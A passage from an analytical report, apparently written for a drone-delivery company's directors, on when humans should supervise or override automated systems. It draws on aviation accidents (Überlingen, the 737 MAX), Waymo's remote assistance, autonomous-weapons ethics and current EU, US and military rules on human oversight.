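The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre, choose a smaller safety margin for low flying, or turn the system off. It doesn't activate during landing or refuelling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, whose trust depended most on the system avoiding false alarms. In another study, cited by Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot said a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off.

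Auto GCAS has weaknesses. Its designers aimed to prevent 98 per cent of the kinds of ground collision that had happened in the past, so some can still happen. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots who trust it too much will fly more aggressively. It can also fail just when the pilot is in trouble. An F-16 that crashed in South Korea had lost Auto GCAS and its navigation system within half a minute in a partial power failure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

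*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) proposes a similar system for small civilian aircraft and also requires a manual disconnect. The Air Force is still expanding and upgrading the F-16 version (Teichmann, 2026, *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*).

### Überlingen and the 737 MAX

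On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that tells one crew to climb and the other to descend when their aircraft converge. According to the 2004 report by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators, a controller in Zurich who was handling two workstations alone noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew kept following the controller's instruction. The aircraft collided about 36 seconds after the TCAS commands.

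TCAS had a correct solution, but it worked only if both crews followed it. The controller didn't know what instructions TCAS had given, so he sent the Tupolev the same way as the Boeing. The BFU put only part of the blame on the crew. It found that the rules and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the Tupolev's pilots had no clear guidance on whether to follow TCAS or the controller. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller says otherwise.

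The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show that people should not always yield to the machine, despite what Überlingen might suggest. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. According to Indonesia's 2019 accident report, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain repeatedly raised it with a switch, but MCAS could start again five seconds after he released the switch. All 189 people on board died. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March after a similar failure, killing 157.

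The Lion Air pilots could have cut power to the motor MCAS was using, as the crew on the aircraft's previous flight had done. But their manuals didn't mention MCAS, and the false sensor reading had set off several other warnings at once. Boeing had counted on pilots to recognise the problem quickly. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than 10 seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

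The committee also describes a failure of supervision after the first crash. The FAA estimated that there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing didn't fix MCAS. It reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash happened before the fix was ready.

### Who should yield

Auto GCAS and MCAS both took control from pilots, but they differ partly in the information they act on. Auto GCAS stops operating when one of its supporting systems fails, whereas the original MCAS kept acting on a false reading from one sensor. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree.

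Auto GCAS and MCAS also differ in how much harm a mistake can do. Auto GCAS acts only when a crash is almost certain, flies a manoeuvre that pilots already know and that moves the aircraft away from the ground, and stops when the path is clear. The original MCAS guarded against a situation that airline pilots hardly ever meet, and its response, repeated at low altitude, could destroy a sound aircraft. The redesigned MCAS acts only once each time the sensors indicate a problem, and the pilots can always overpower it by pulling on the control column.

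Pilots also knew about Auto GCAS, had trained with it and could turn it off. At Überlingen, the machine's advice was sound and the crew could hear it, but nobody had settled whether it overrode the controller's instructions. In the last seconds, priority should go to whichever side has reliable information that the other lacks, provided it can act without creating a new danger. That side may not be the one that flies better. Everyone involved has to know the rule beforehand.

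For the parcel drones, the monitor could override both the controller and the supervisor when an obstacle is closer than the stopping distance. In all other cases, the supervisor's landing command would take priority. If the drone is over a road when the supervisor presses the button, the monitor could move the landing to the nearest clear spot, but not cancel it.

### Remote assistance for driverless cars

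Remote assistants supervise Waymo's driverless taxis by answering requests for help, without driving or watching the cars. A car sends a request when its software meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure. The assistant answers a question or suggests a path, and the software decides whether and how to follow the advice. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo says that the exchange takes seconds and that the car usually resolves the question before anyone replies. The car handles emergency braking and swerving by itself.

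This arrangement needs few people. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The cars provide more than 400,000 rides a week, so the assistants would have less than two minutes per ride on average, even if they never paused. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of that time they use. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their staff intervene, and his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven refused to answer.

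According to Waymo's own figures, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death over their first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers in the same areas. This shows that a fleet can achieve a good record without a person watching every car, but not how much the assistants contributed, because the figures cover the whole service.

Because the car doesn't depend on a quick answer, delays matter less than in remote driving. Waymo's typical one-way signal delay is 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to those in the Philippines. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, says in its own letter that a truck will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if it gets no answer. Tesla also lets its staff steer a car remotely as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour.

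Remote assistance can fail when the person gives a wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", the assistant replied "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. A senator's office suspects the assistant may have lacked a US driving licence, but the NTSB says the assistant was in Michigan, not overseas.

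Waymo and the other companies say their cars can reject unsafe advice. This protects against a suggested path that would hit a cyclist, because the car can detect the cyclist, but much less against a wrong answer to a question the car's software couldn't settle. Waiting behind the bus would have delayed the car by a minute, while driving on could have killed a child. For questions like that, the company could require two assistants to agree before the car moves.

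Waymo's violations around stopped school buses also show the limits of correcting a fleet afterwards. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened its inquiry because of a media report about an incident in Atlanta in September 2025, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update in December, after Texas officials had counted at least 19 violations. Two more incidents followed in January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports another on 25 March.

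Assistants are also useful once an emergency is over. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, the car braked by itself. An assistant then called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

### Matching the supervision to the failure

The directors can choose a form of supervision for each kind of failure based on how much time there is to respond, how good the safe state is and how serious the consequences of a false stop would be.

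| Time to act | Safe state | Cost of a false stop | Suitable supervision | Example from the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 seconds | Good | Low | On-board monitor and backup | Wall ahead: brake and hover |
| Under 5 seconds | Poor | High | On-board monitor that acts only if two sensors agree | All motors stop: open the parachute |
| 10 seconds or more | Good | Low | Alarm and abort button | Drift towards a building: hover, then land |
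| Minutes | Good if someone picks the place | Moderate | Remote assistance, with an automatic landing if nobody replies | Battery running low |
| Any | None | Any | Limits before take-off, or no flight | Route over a crowd |
| No warning before the crash | Any | Any | Log review and grounding | Faulty software update |

Between 5 and 10 seconds, the choice depends on how the company's own supervisors do in tests with unannounced faults.

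A supervisor had 2.5 seconds to respond to a motor failure, which was long enough for only about half of the responses. An on-board monitor can open the parachute within a tenth of a second, but opening it by mistake would drop a working drone into the street. MCAS illustrates this danger, so the monitor should open the parachute only when both the motor-speed readings and the accelerometer show that the drone is falling.

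No one can supervise the drift without new equipment. Suppose the company adds a second position system and has the monitor stop the drone and sound an alarm when the two positions differ by 5 metres. A drone drifting at half a metre per second triggers the alarm after 10 seconds, when it is still 15 metres from the building. The supervisor then has time to look at the camera picture and choose a place to land. If both position systems fail in the same way, the drone will still hit the building.

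When the battery runs low, the drone can send a proposed landing site to an assistant to check whether it is clear. The assistant has three minutes to answer before the drone has to start its descent. If no answer arrives, the drone lands at a site the company approved before the flight.

Under this arrangement, nobody has to watch flights that are going well. If one flight in 50 produces an alarm or a question, the company's staff will handle about 2,000 such flights a year, or five or six a day. Keeping two people on duty for 12 hours every day takes about five full-time employees, compared with 23 to watch every flight. But these five will hear only about problems that the software detects. The directors could spend part of the savings on engineers who search the logs and the simulator for failures that the monitor misses.

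## Reasons to keep people in charge of a machine that performs better

The directors' seventh question is whether there is any reason to keep people in charge if their tests show that supervision adds no safety. Most of the arguments come from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Only some of these arguments apply to the company, because weapons are meant to kill and a parcel drone would kill only by accident.

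### Who can answer for a death

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft flown by a sophisticated AI that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. It has not malfunctioned. It might, for instance, have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow's argument runs roughly like this:

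1. People can fight a war justly only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers can't answer for these deaths if they warned the buyers of the weapon's limits, because a machine that learns from experience makes choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commanding officer can't, because the machine chose the target.
4. The machine can't, because holding it responsible would mean punishing it, and it can't suffer.
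5. So nobody can, and it is wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow bases the first premise on the respect we owe even to enemies. He thinks someone must accept responsibility for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who did it and why. He compares the weapon to a child soldier, who makes decisions that no commander controls but is too young to be held responsible for them.

A rule that a person must approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but Sparrow doubts that armies would keep it. Combat is getting faster, the enemy can jam the radio link, and a weapon that waits for approval will lose to one that doesn't. He adds that a pilot who approves an attack may be relying on a computer to identify the enemy. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado relied on a computer in much the same way.

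Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree that someone must be responsible but think a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. This would guarantee that somebody answers for the deaths, but it would not give that person any more control over the weapon, and Sparrow objected to blaming the officer because the officer lacked control. Volunteering makes the blame less unfair, but an army could use a volunteer to avoid asking whether it should have sent the weapon at all.

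Sparrow's argument applies only to highly autonomous machines. He accepts that existing weapons are like long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the firing accepts the risk that shells will miss and is therefore responsible when they do. A learned controller that turns position estimates into motor commands is much closer to the artillery shell than to the child soldier. The company's directors know that the improved controller will crash on about ten flights a year. They can't say which ten, but they chose to accept the risk and can fairly be held responsible for it.

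### Tracking and tracing

A company can lose track of who is responsible even for a simple machine. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out two conditions for a system to be under meaningful human control, adapted from a theory of when people are responsible for their ordinary actions. On that theory, a person controls an action if the process that led to it was their own and would have responded to good reasons for doing something else. Someone who has been brainwashed fails the first test, and someone acting under a powerful drug fails the second.

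The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so the test is how it would behave if those facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake. It relied on the background, because most of the wolves stood in snow, and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a drone that has landed on 1,000 empty lawns meets the condition only if it would have landed elsewhere had a child been playing on one of them. The 1,000 landings don't show that it would have, because software that had only learned to land on grass would have the same record.

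The reasons can belong to designers, lawmakers or others involved, as well as the operator, and people can disagree about whose reasons count. Engineers can also meet the condition by changing the surroundings instead of the machine. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists can meet it on a road with separate lanes for them, and a parcel drone that can't recognise people could meet it by flying along a river.

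The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may fairly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case where everyone means well but nobody meets the condition, because the programmers who know a weapon's limits leave responsibility to the commanders, and the commanders accept it but overestimate the weapon.

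That person may have acted long before the accident. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash but is responsible for having started to drink. So neither condition requires anyone to watch the machine. Watching alone does not satisfy them either, since a person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on controls very little. Operators have a duty to check beforehand whether the system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check possible. If the company's supervisors discover that their map repeats the controller's own position estimate, they should object before the shift starts.

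Meeting the conditions for meaningful control doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to gain an advantage has meaningful control over it and is guilty of what it does.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is stricter about timing. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* sets out the view that input in earlier phases can't substitute for control when the weapon is in use. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) treats an attack as beginning when a person activates the weapon, so control during use doesn't have to mean someone at the controls. When activating the weapon, the person must judge whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful. This is possible only if strict limits on the targets, area and duration keep the number of possible outcomes small. The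 ICRC also wants effective supervision and a way to intervene, so it asks for more than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do, but both accept that much of the control takes place before the machine acts.

They also doubt whether commanders know enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a former war-crimes prosecutor's list of what a general would have to consider, including whether the enemy could tamper with the software and whether staff could switch the weapon off immediately. A general may be unable to assess all this even if an official procedure requires it.

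### Letting a machine decide to kill

The dignity argument applies however well the machine performs. According to the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), which reports on a meeting with independent experts, it matters how someone comes to be killed as well as whether they are. The argument's first premise is that a decision to kill someone respects their humanity only if another person made it deliberately and considered alternatives. The second is that a machine can't do this, because it only compares sensor readings with a stored description of a target. On these premises, leaving the decision to a machine violates the victim's dignity, even if the victim is a lawful target and the machine makes no mistake.

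Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, said that the victims of autonomous weapons become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". The ICRC points out that a soldier can decide to spare an enemy whom the law allows them to shoot, whereas a machine attacks whenever a target matches the description it was given.

*Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to a later article by Sparrow, disputes that using autonomous weapons shows less respect for people than using accepted weapons. A bomber crew, it notes, rarely considers each person on the ground. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who accepts bombers but not autonomous weapons. The ICRC has a partial answer. It compares autonomous weapons to landmines, whose users don't know who will set them off, and it condemns anti-personnel mines. But a bomber crew at least chooses a particular place and time.

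The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) argues that even if autonomous weapons violate dignity, the violation will often be invisible, because it may be impossible to tell from the wreckage whether a person or a program chose the target. The article also notes that China's submissions to the UN's expert group included essentially all of the Red Cross's objections except the one about dignity, so the idea may have less support outside the West. Neither point refutes the dignity objection, since a wrong can be hard to see and some governments may fail to recognise it, but a ban based on dignity alone would be hard to enforce.

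In its 2026 paper, the ICRC calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and for strict limits on those that target objects. According to Al-Monitor (2026), experts knew of no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons directly against people as of August 2026.

The argument hardly applies to parcel drones. If a drone falls on a pedestrian, the company has been careless or unlucky, but nothing decided that this pedestrian should die. The argument would apply only if engineers wrote software to choose which of two people a failing drone should hit.

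### Deciding what counts as better

The rules of a race define winning, so the builders of a racing drone can leave much to training. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) draws a similar distinction in policing, between narrow tasks and open-ended analysis. Developers of an AI system for one narrow task decide in advance what counts as a right answer. An image classifier, for example, either names the correct category or doesn't. An open-ended analysis has no such standard and can mislead its readers even if every sentence in it is true.

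Parcel delivery lies somewhere in between. The drone either delivers the parcel or it doesn't, but people can disagree about what makes a good delivery service. Suppose a company can send all its flights either straight over a housing estate or along a river, which takes two minutes longer. The direct route saves more than 3,300 hours a year in total, but people on the estate hear a drone every two or three minutes, 12 hours a day. A controller with better lap times might make both routes faster and safer, but somebody would still have to decide whether the time saved is worth the noise, and the residents have a claim to take part in that decision.

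Even if a machine surveyed the residents, predicted what they would accept and set the weights in the reward function accordingly, the standard would be the residents' own preferences. People would still have to decide whose preferences count and what to do when they conflict.

A more damaging objection is that the argument justifies very little supervision. The directors could choose the route at one meeting, with residents present, and review it once a year, without needing anyone at a screen. In less well-defined work, people would have to make such choices more often, but checking the machine's work would also be harder. Relins and Birks argue that human-in-the-loop oversight rests on assumptions that don't hold for general-purpose AI. A reviewer with no agreed standard of success can't easily tell a good answer from a persuasive one.

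### When a human hand costs lives

The roboticist Ronald Arkin emphasises the drawbacks of human control. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, 2010) cites a US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent reported mistreating non-combatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property needlessly. Seventeen per cent agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents, and fewer than half would report a team member for unethical behaviour.

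Arkin expects robots to do better than soldiers eventually. A robot doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself, and engineers can build it without anger or fear. It also doesn't have to disregard information that contradicts its expectations, as people under stress tend to do. Arkin says this tendency may have contributed to a US warship shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he concludes that if robots come to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, there may be a moral duty to use them.

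If soldiers would kill 100 civilians in a campaign and robots would kill 80, an army that insists on soldiers accepts 20 more civilian deaths to keep people in charge of the decision. The company faces the same choice on a smaller scale. In one of the earlier examples, human takeovers added 41 crashes a year. If one crash in 20 injures somebody, letting people take over injures about two more people a year, and they could reasonably expect the company to justify that.

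Arkin's evidence is much weaker than his logic. The survey shows that soldiers often fall short, but there are no matching figures for robots. Arkin lists telling combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems" still to solve, and he expects success only in narrow situations and not soon. He also supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. The Tornado case shows that a machine without fear or anger can still misjudge a target. Some of the benefits he lists also don't require letting a robot decide to fire. Robots could watch for war crimes and report them, and better sensors could inform a human decision.

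If good evidence did appear, though, those who want a person to make each decision would have to say how many lives that is worth. This is hardest for supporters of the dignity argument, who object to the machine's decision itself, and easier for those who care mainly about responsibility. Arkin agrees that a human must always bear responsibility for using such a weapon, and under the tracing condition, a person can bear that responsibility without aiming the weapon.

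### Operators who absorb the blame

A person who is present but has little control can end up taking the blame for everyone else. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, names this position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the crash of Air France 447, after which the public focused heavily on the pilots, although the automation's design had contributed to their confusion.

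The crash in Tempe partly fits the description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, but they charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She was partly to blame because she had been looking at her phone, but she had no say in how Uber set up and staffed the car.

Elish's argument is a reason to change who gets blamed, but not necessarily to remove the operator. The parcel company could put in writing which failures its supervisors are responsible for. It would be fair to blame a supervisor who ignored a low-battery alarm for three minutes, but not one who had a tenth of a second to avoid a wall.

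Ben Green (2022) goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argues that most people can't do the oversight these policies require, but that the policies reassure the public anyway. He says they let agencies "adopt flawed algorithms" and "shirk accountability" for the harm (quoted in Wilson and colleagues). If Green is right, an ineffective supervisor can be worse than none, because without one the agency would have to defend the algorithm on its merits.

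Green's first step doesn't always hold. In the Google DeepMind experiment described earlier, people successfully corrected a fact-checking system when they saw only the cases in which it had low confidence. So an organisation has to test whether its overseers can do the job. Green similarly proposes that agencies should have to produce evidence that their oversight works, and submit it to public review, before they adopt an algorithm. If the parcel company's tests show that its supervisors miss most failures, it shouldn't tell a town council that "a trained person watches every flight". The statement would be true, but the council could approve a route because it wrongly assumed that the supervisors would catch most failures.

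### A race, a delivery and an attack

MonoRace meets both conditions during a race, as long as the organisers keep people off the course. Few moral reasons are relevant there, and the network reflects the builders' own trade-off between speed and crashes. None of the network's 24 inputs describes a person, so the drone would not react if a marshal walked onto the course. Tracking therefore depends partly on the barrier around the course. The drone meets the tracing condition because its builders understand its weaknesses in detail and know that people would hold them to account for an injury. Neither condition requires anyone to correct individual motor commands, which nobody could do in time.

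The company's original supervisor can fail both conditions. Suppose that in the slow drift described earlier, someone is sitting on a balcony in the drone's path. The supervisor has good reason to stop the drone, but the map doesn't show the drift, so that reason has no effect on what the drone does and tracking fails. The supervisor knows that people will blame whoever was watching, but doesn't know that the map can be wrong in this way. The engineers do know, but they assume the supervisor will notice. As with the programmers and commanders, nobody meets both parts of the tracing condition. A second supervisor watching the same map wouldn't see the drift either.

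The directors can fix this without asking anyone to react faster. The second position system and monitor proposed earlier would make the drone's behavior depend on the reason that matters, the need to avoid hitting people. The directors could then appoint a safety manager who reads the test results, sets the limits, can ground the fleet, and has accepted responsibility for those decisions in writing. She might never watch a flight. Because she can't foresee every failure, she would have to keep the drones within the conditions in which engineers have tested them. If she lacked the authority to ground the fleet, or had never seen the test results, she too would be in a crumple zone, taking the blame for accidents she had little power to prevent.

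In the attack, an operator picks out a particular vehicle, and the drone flies the last stretch by itself after jamming cuts the link. The ICRC doesn't regard a weapon as autonomous merely because it locks on to a target that someone has already chosen. The operator knows what the drone will hit, where and roughly when, unlike someone who sends out a drone to attack any armoured vehicle it finds within several square kilometres over the next few hours. If the operator understands how the drone can fail and accepts responsibility for the strike, the tracing condition is met.

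Whether the drone meets the tracking condition depends on how much can change after the link is lost. At 25 metres per second, the drone takes 40 seconds to fly one kilometre. In that time, someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 60 metres, and a car at 50 km/h covers more than 500. A family could reach the target before the drone does, even if the street was empty when the operator last saw it. If the operator is allowed to lock on only within 125 metres, the drone arrives within five seconds, and a pedestrian can cover only 7.5 metres. The type of target also matters, because a tank remains the same kind of target after 40 seconds, while a soldier may have surrendered.

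## What laws and military rules require

The directors' eighth question is what the rules require, regardless of the directors' own test results. A rule on supervision can require a person to be present, require that person to have certain powers, or require proof that the powers work. A good test of each rule is to apply it to the supervisor who has 0.1 seconds to keep a drone from hitting a wall. That supervisor is at the screen and has a landing button but can't prevent the crash.

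### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and its Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people who do this must be able to:

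- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

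These powers put a person on the loop, without requiring anyone to approve each output. The main exception is remote identification from faces or other biometric data, where two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

The supervisor of a drone heading for the wall has a stop button, but it's hard to call the oversight effective if the button can never prevent the crash. Article 14 requires measures in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so the provider could argue that an on-board monitor handles walls while people handle slower failures. This reading seems sensible, but no court has ruled on it because the duties don't apply yet.

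Article 14 sets no minimum share of faults that overseers must catch. The provider has to test the system and document which oversight measures it needs, but the article does not expressly require a trial with planted faults to measure that share. The duty on automation bias is also modest, given how poorly people detect rare failures even when they are trying to stay alert.

The high-risk duties are now due to start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, delayed them ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026).

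Neither date matters much to the parcel company, because the AI Act leaves drones to EU aviation law. The Act requires only that the European Commission take Article 14 and the articles around it into account when it writes new aviation rules. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published a first proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025. Until such rules take effect, the directors have to look at existing drone law.

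### Remote pilots in European and American law

EU aviation law defines a remote pilot as the person responsible for conducting a drone's flight safely, either by steering it or, when it flies automatically, by monitoring its course and remaining able to change that course at any time. A pilot who monitors an automatic flight in this way is "on the loop". A supervisor who reacts too late to stop the drone from hitting a wall still meets the definition on paper, because the drone will obey the late command.

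But European law doesn't always require a remote pilot. Regulation 2019/947, the main EU regulation on drone flights, defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot can't intervene. The regulation sorts flights by risk, and EASA's guidance rules out autonomous operations in the "open" category, where people fly without prior permission. Parcel flights beyond the pilot's sight normally belong in the "specific" category, where the operator needs an authorisation from the national aviation authority. Autonomous operations are possible there if the operator's written procedures assign the pilot's usual responsibilities, such as breaking off a dangerous flight. So a European authority could allow the company to fly without anyone able to intervene.

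To get an authorisation, the company would usually use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). It would estimate the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and those estimates would determine which safety objectives it has to meet. The objectives cover the crew's training and fitness, protection against human error, and whether the displays confuse or tire the people who use them. Each objective is assessed on how much safety a measure adds and how well the operator has shown that it does so. At the lowest level of assurance, the operator can simply declare that it meets the objective. At the next level, it has to supply evidence, such as test results, and at the highest, a competent outside body has to check the claim.

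Where the chance of meeting another aircraft is low, SORA allows up to five seconds between the pilot's command and the drone's response, and up to a minute for the drone to descend out of the way. Those limits make sense when someone spots a light aircraft a few kilometres away, but they would be too long to keep a drone from hitting the wall. The company therefore can't treat an approved delay as proof that its supervisors can prevent every kind of crash.

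Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations sets the basic rules for small drones in the United States. Each flight needs a remote pilot in command, who is directly responsible for it and must be able to direct the drone well enough to keep it within the rules. In its guidance on automated flights, the FAA explains that the pilot must be able to change the route or altitude or order an immediate landing. A landing button would meet this requirement, and Part 107 doesn't require evidence that pilots press it in time. To qualify, pilots must pass a written test of aviation knowledge, but they don't have to take a flying test.

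Under Part 107, a person may be the remote pilot of only one drone at a time unless the FAA grants a waiver, and the pilot or an observer must normally be able to see the drone. The FAA doesn't waive the sight rule for companies that carry other people's goods for payment. Delivery companies have therefore used air-carrier certificates under Part 135, together with exemptions, and the FAA has let some of them put one pilot in charge of several drones.

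In the cheaper arrangement that the directors considered, two people on duty would respond to alarms. At 100,000 flights a year and 12 hours a day, the company starts about 23 flights an hour. If each lasts 20 minutes, seven or eight drones are in the air at once, so each person would be responsible for about four. This arrangement is unlawful under Part 107 without a waiver, even if the company could prove it was safer than having one person watch each drone.

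The FAA proposed a different approach in August 2025. Its draft Part 108 covers flights beyond the pilot's sight. A company would appoint an operations supervisor, responsible for the whole operation, and flight coordinators, who would oversee the flights and intervene when necessary. The coordinators wouldn't need pilot's certificates, because the drones would have simplified controls instead of sticks. The draft is much closer to the arrangement the directors have in mind, but they should check which rules are in force when they start flying.

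### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Directive 3000.09 is the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. The current edition, from January 2023, requires developers to design weapons with autonomous functions so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This wording doesn't require a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A person has to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. The service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports.

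AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also requires that developers test weapons under realistic conditions and that people be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or stop or request further instructions.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially. Learned controllers would often need a new review, because each round of retraining changes the algorithm.

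Some defensive weapons are exempt from the senior review, including those that protect a base or ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The exemption covers only "operator-supervised" weapons, which the directive defines as ones whose operators can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A weapon whose operator could never act in time wouldn't fit that definition, so it shouldn't qualify for the exemption. The directive would still allow the Pentagon to use it after the full review.

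In June 2026, President Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The Pentagon hadn't released the new version by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, an agency report based on The Washington Post. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a more basic problem, that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

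The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, says the doctrine describes an expected shift from systems in which a human starts each action (in the loop) to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (on the loop). The doctrine also says that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

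Congress may add its own requirements. Senators Coons and Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would write rules on reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate's draft defence bill would also make the Pentagon study how AI affects the skills that troops need to retain. The directors had the same worry about their supervisors' skills. The association considers the draft's prospects uncertain.

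It is also unclear how closely project teams follow the Pentagon's existing rules. A separate memo from 2021 encourages real-time monitoring of military AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, and four said their project's requirements didn't align with the memo. Some of the projects were at an early stage. The office responsible for teaching the guidelines had filled three of its 10 posts.

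### What the weapons experts agreed on

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

The group defined these weapons by their capabilities rather than their makers' intentions. Its chair explained in a recorded statement that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning the attack have picked out themselves, not a category from which the weapon selects (United Nations transcript). A drone that finishes an attack on a vehicle its operator has selected therefore seems to fall outside the definition.

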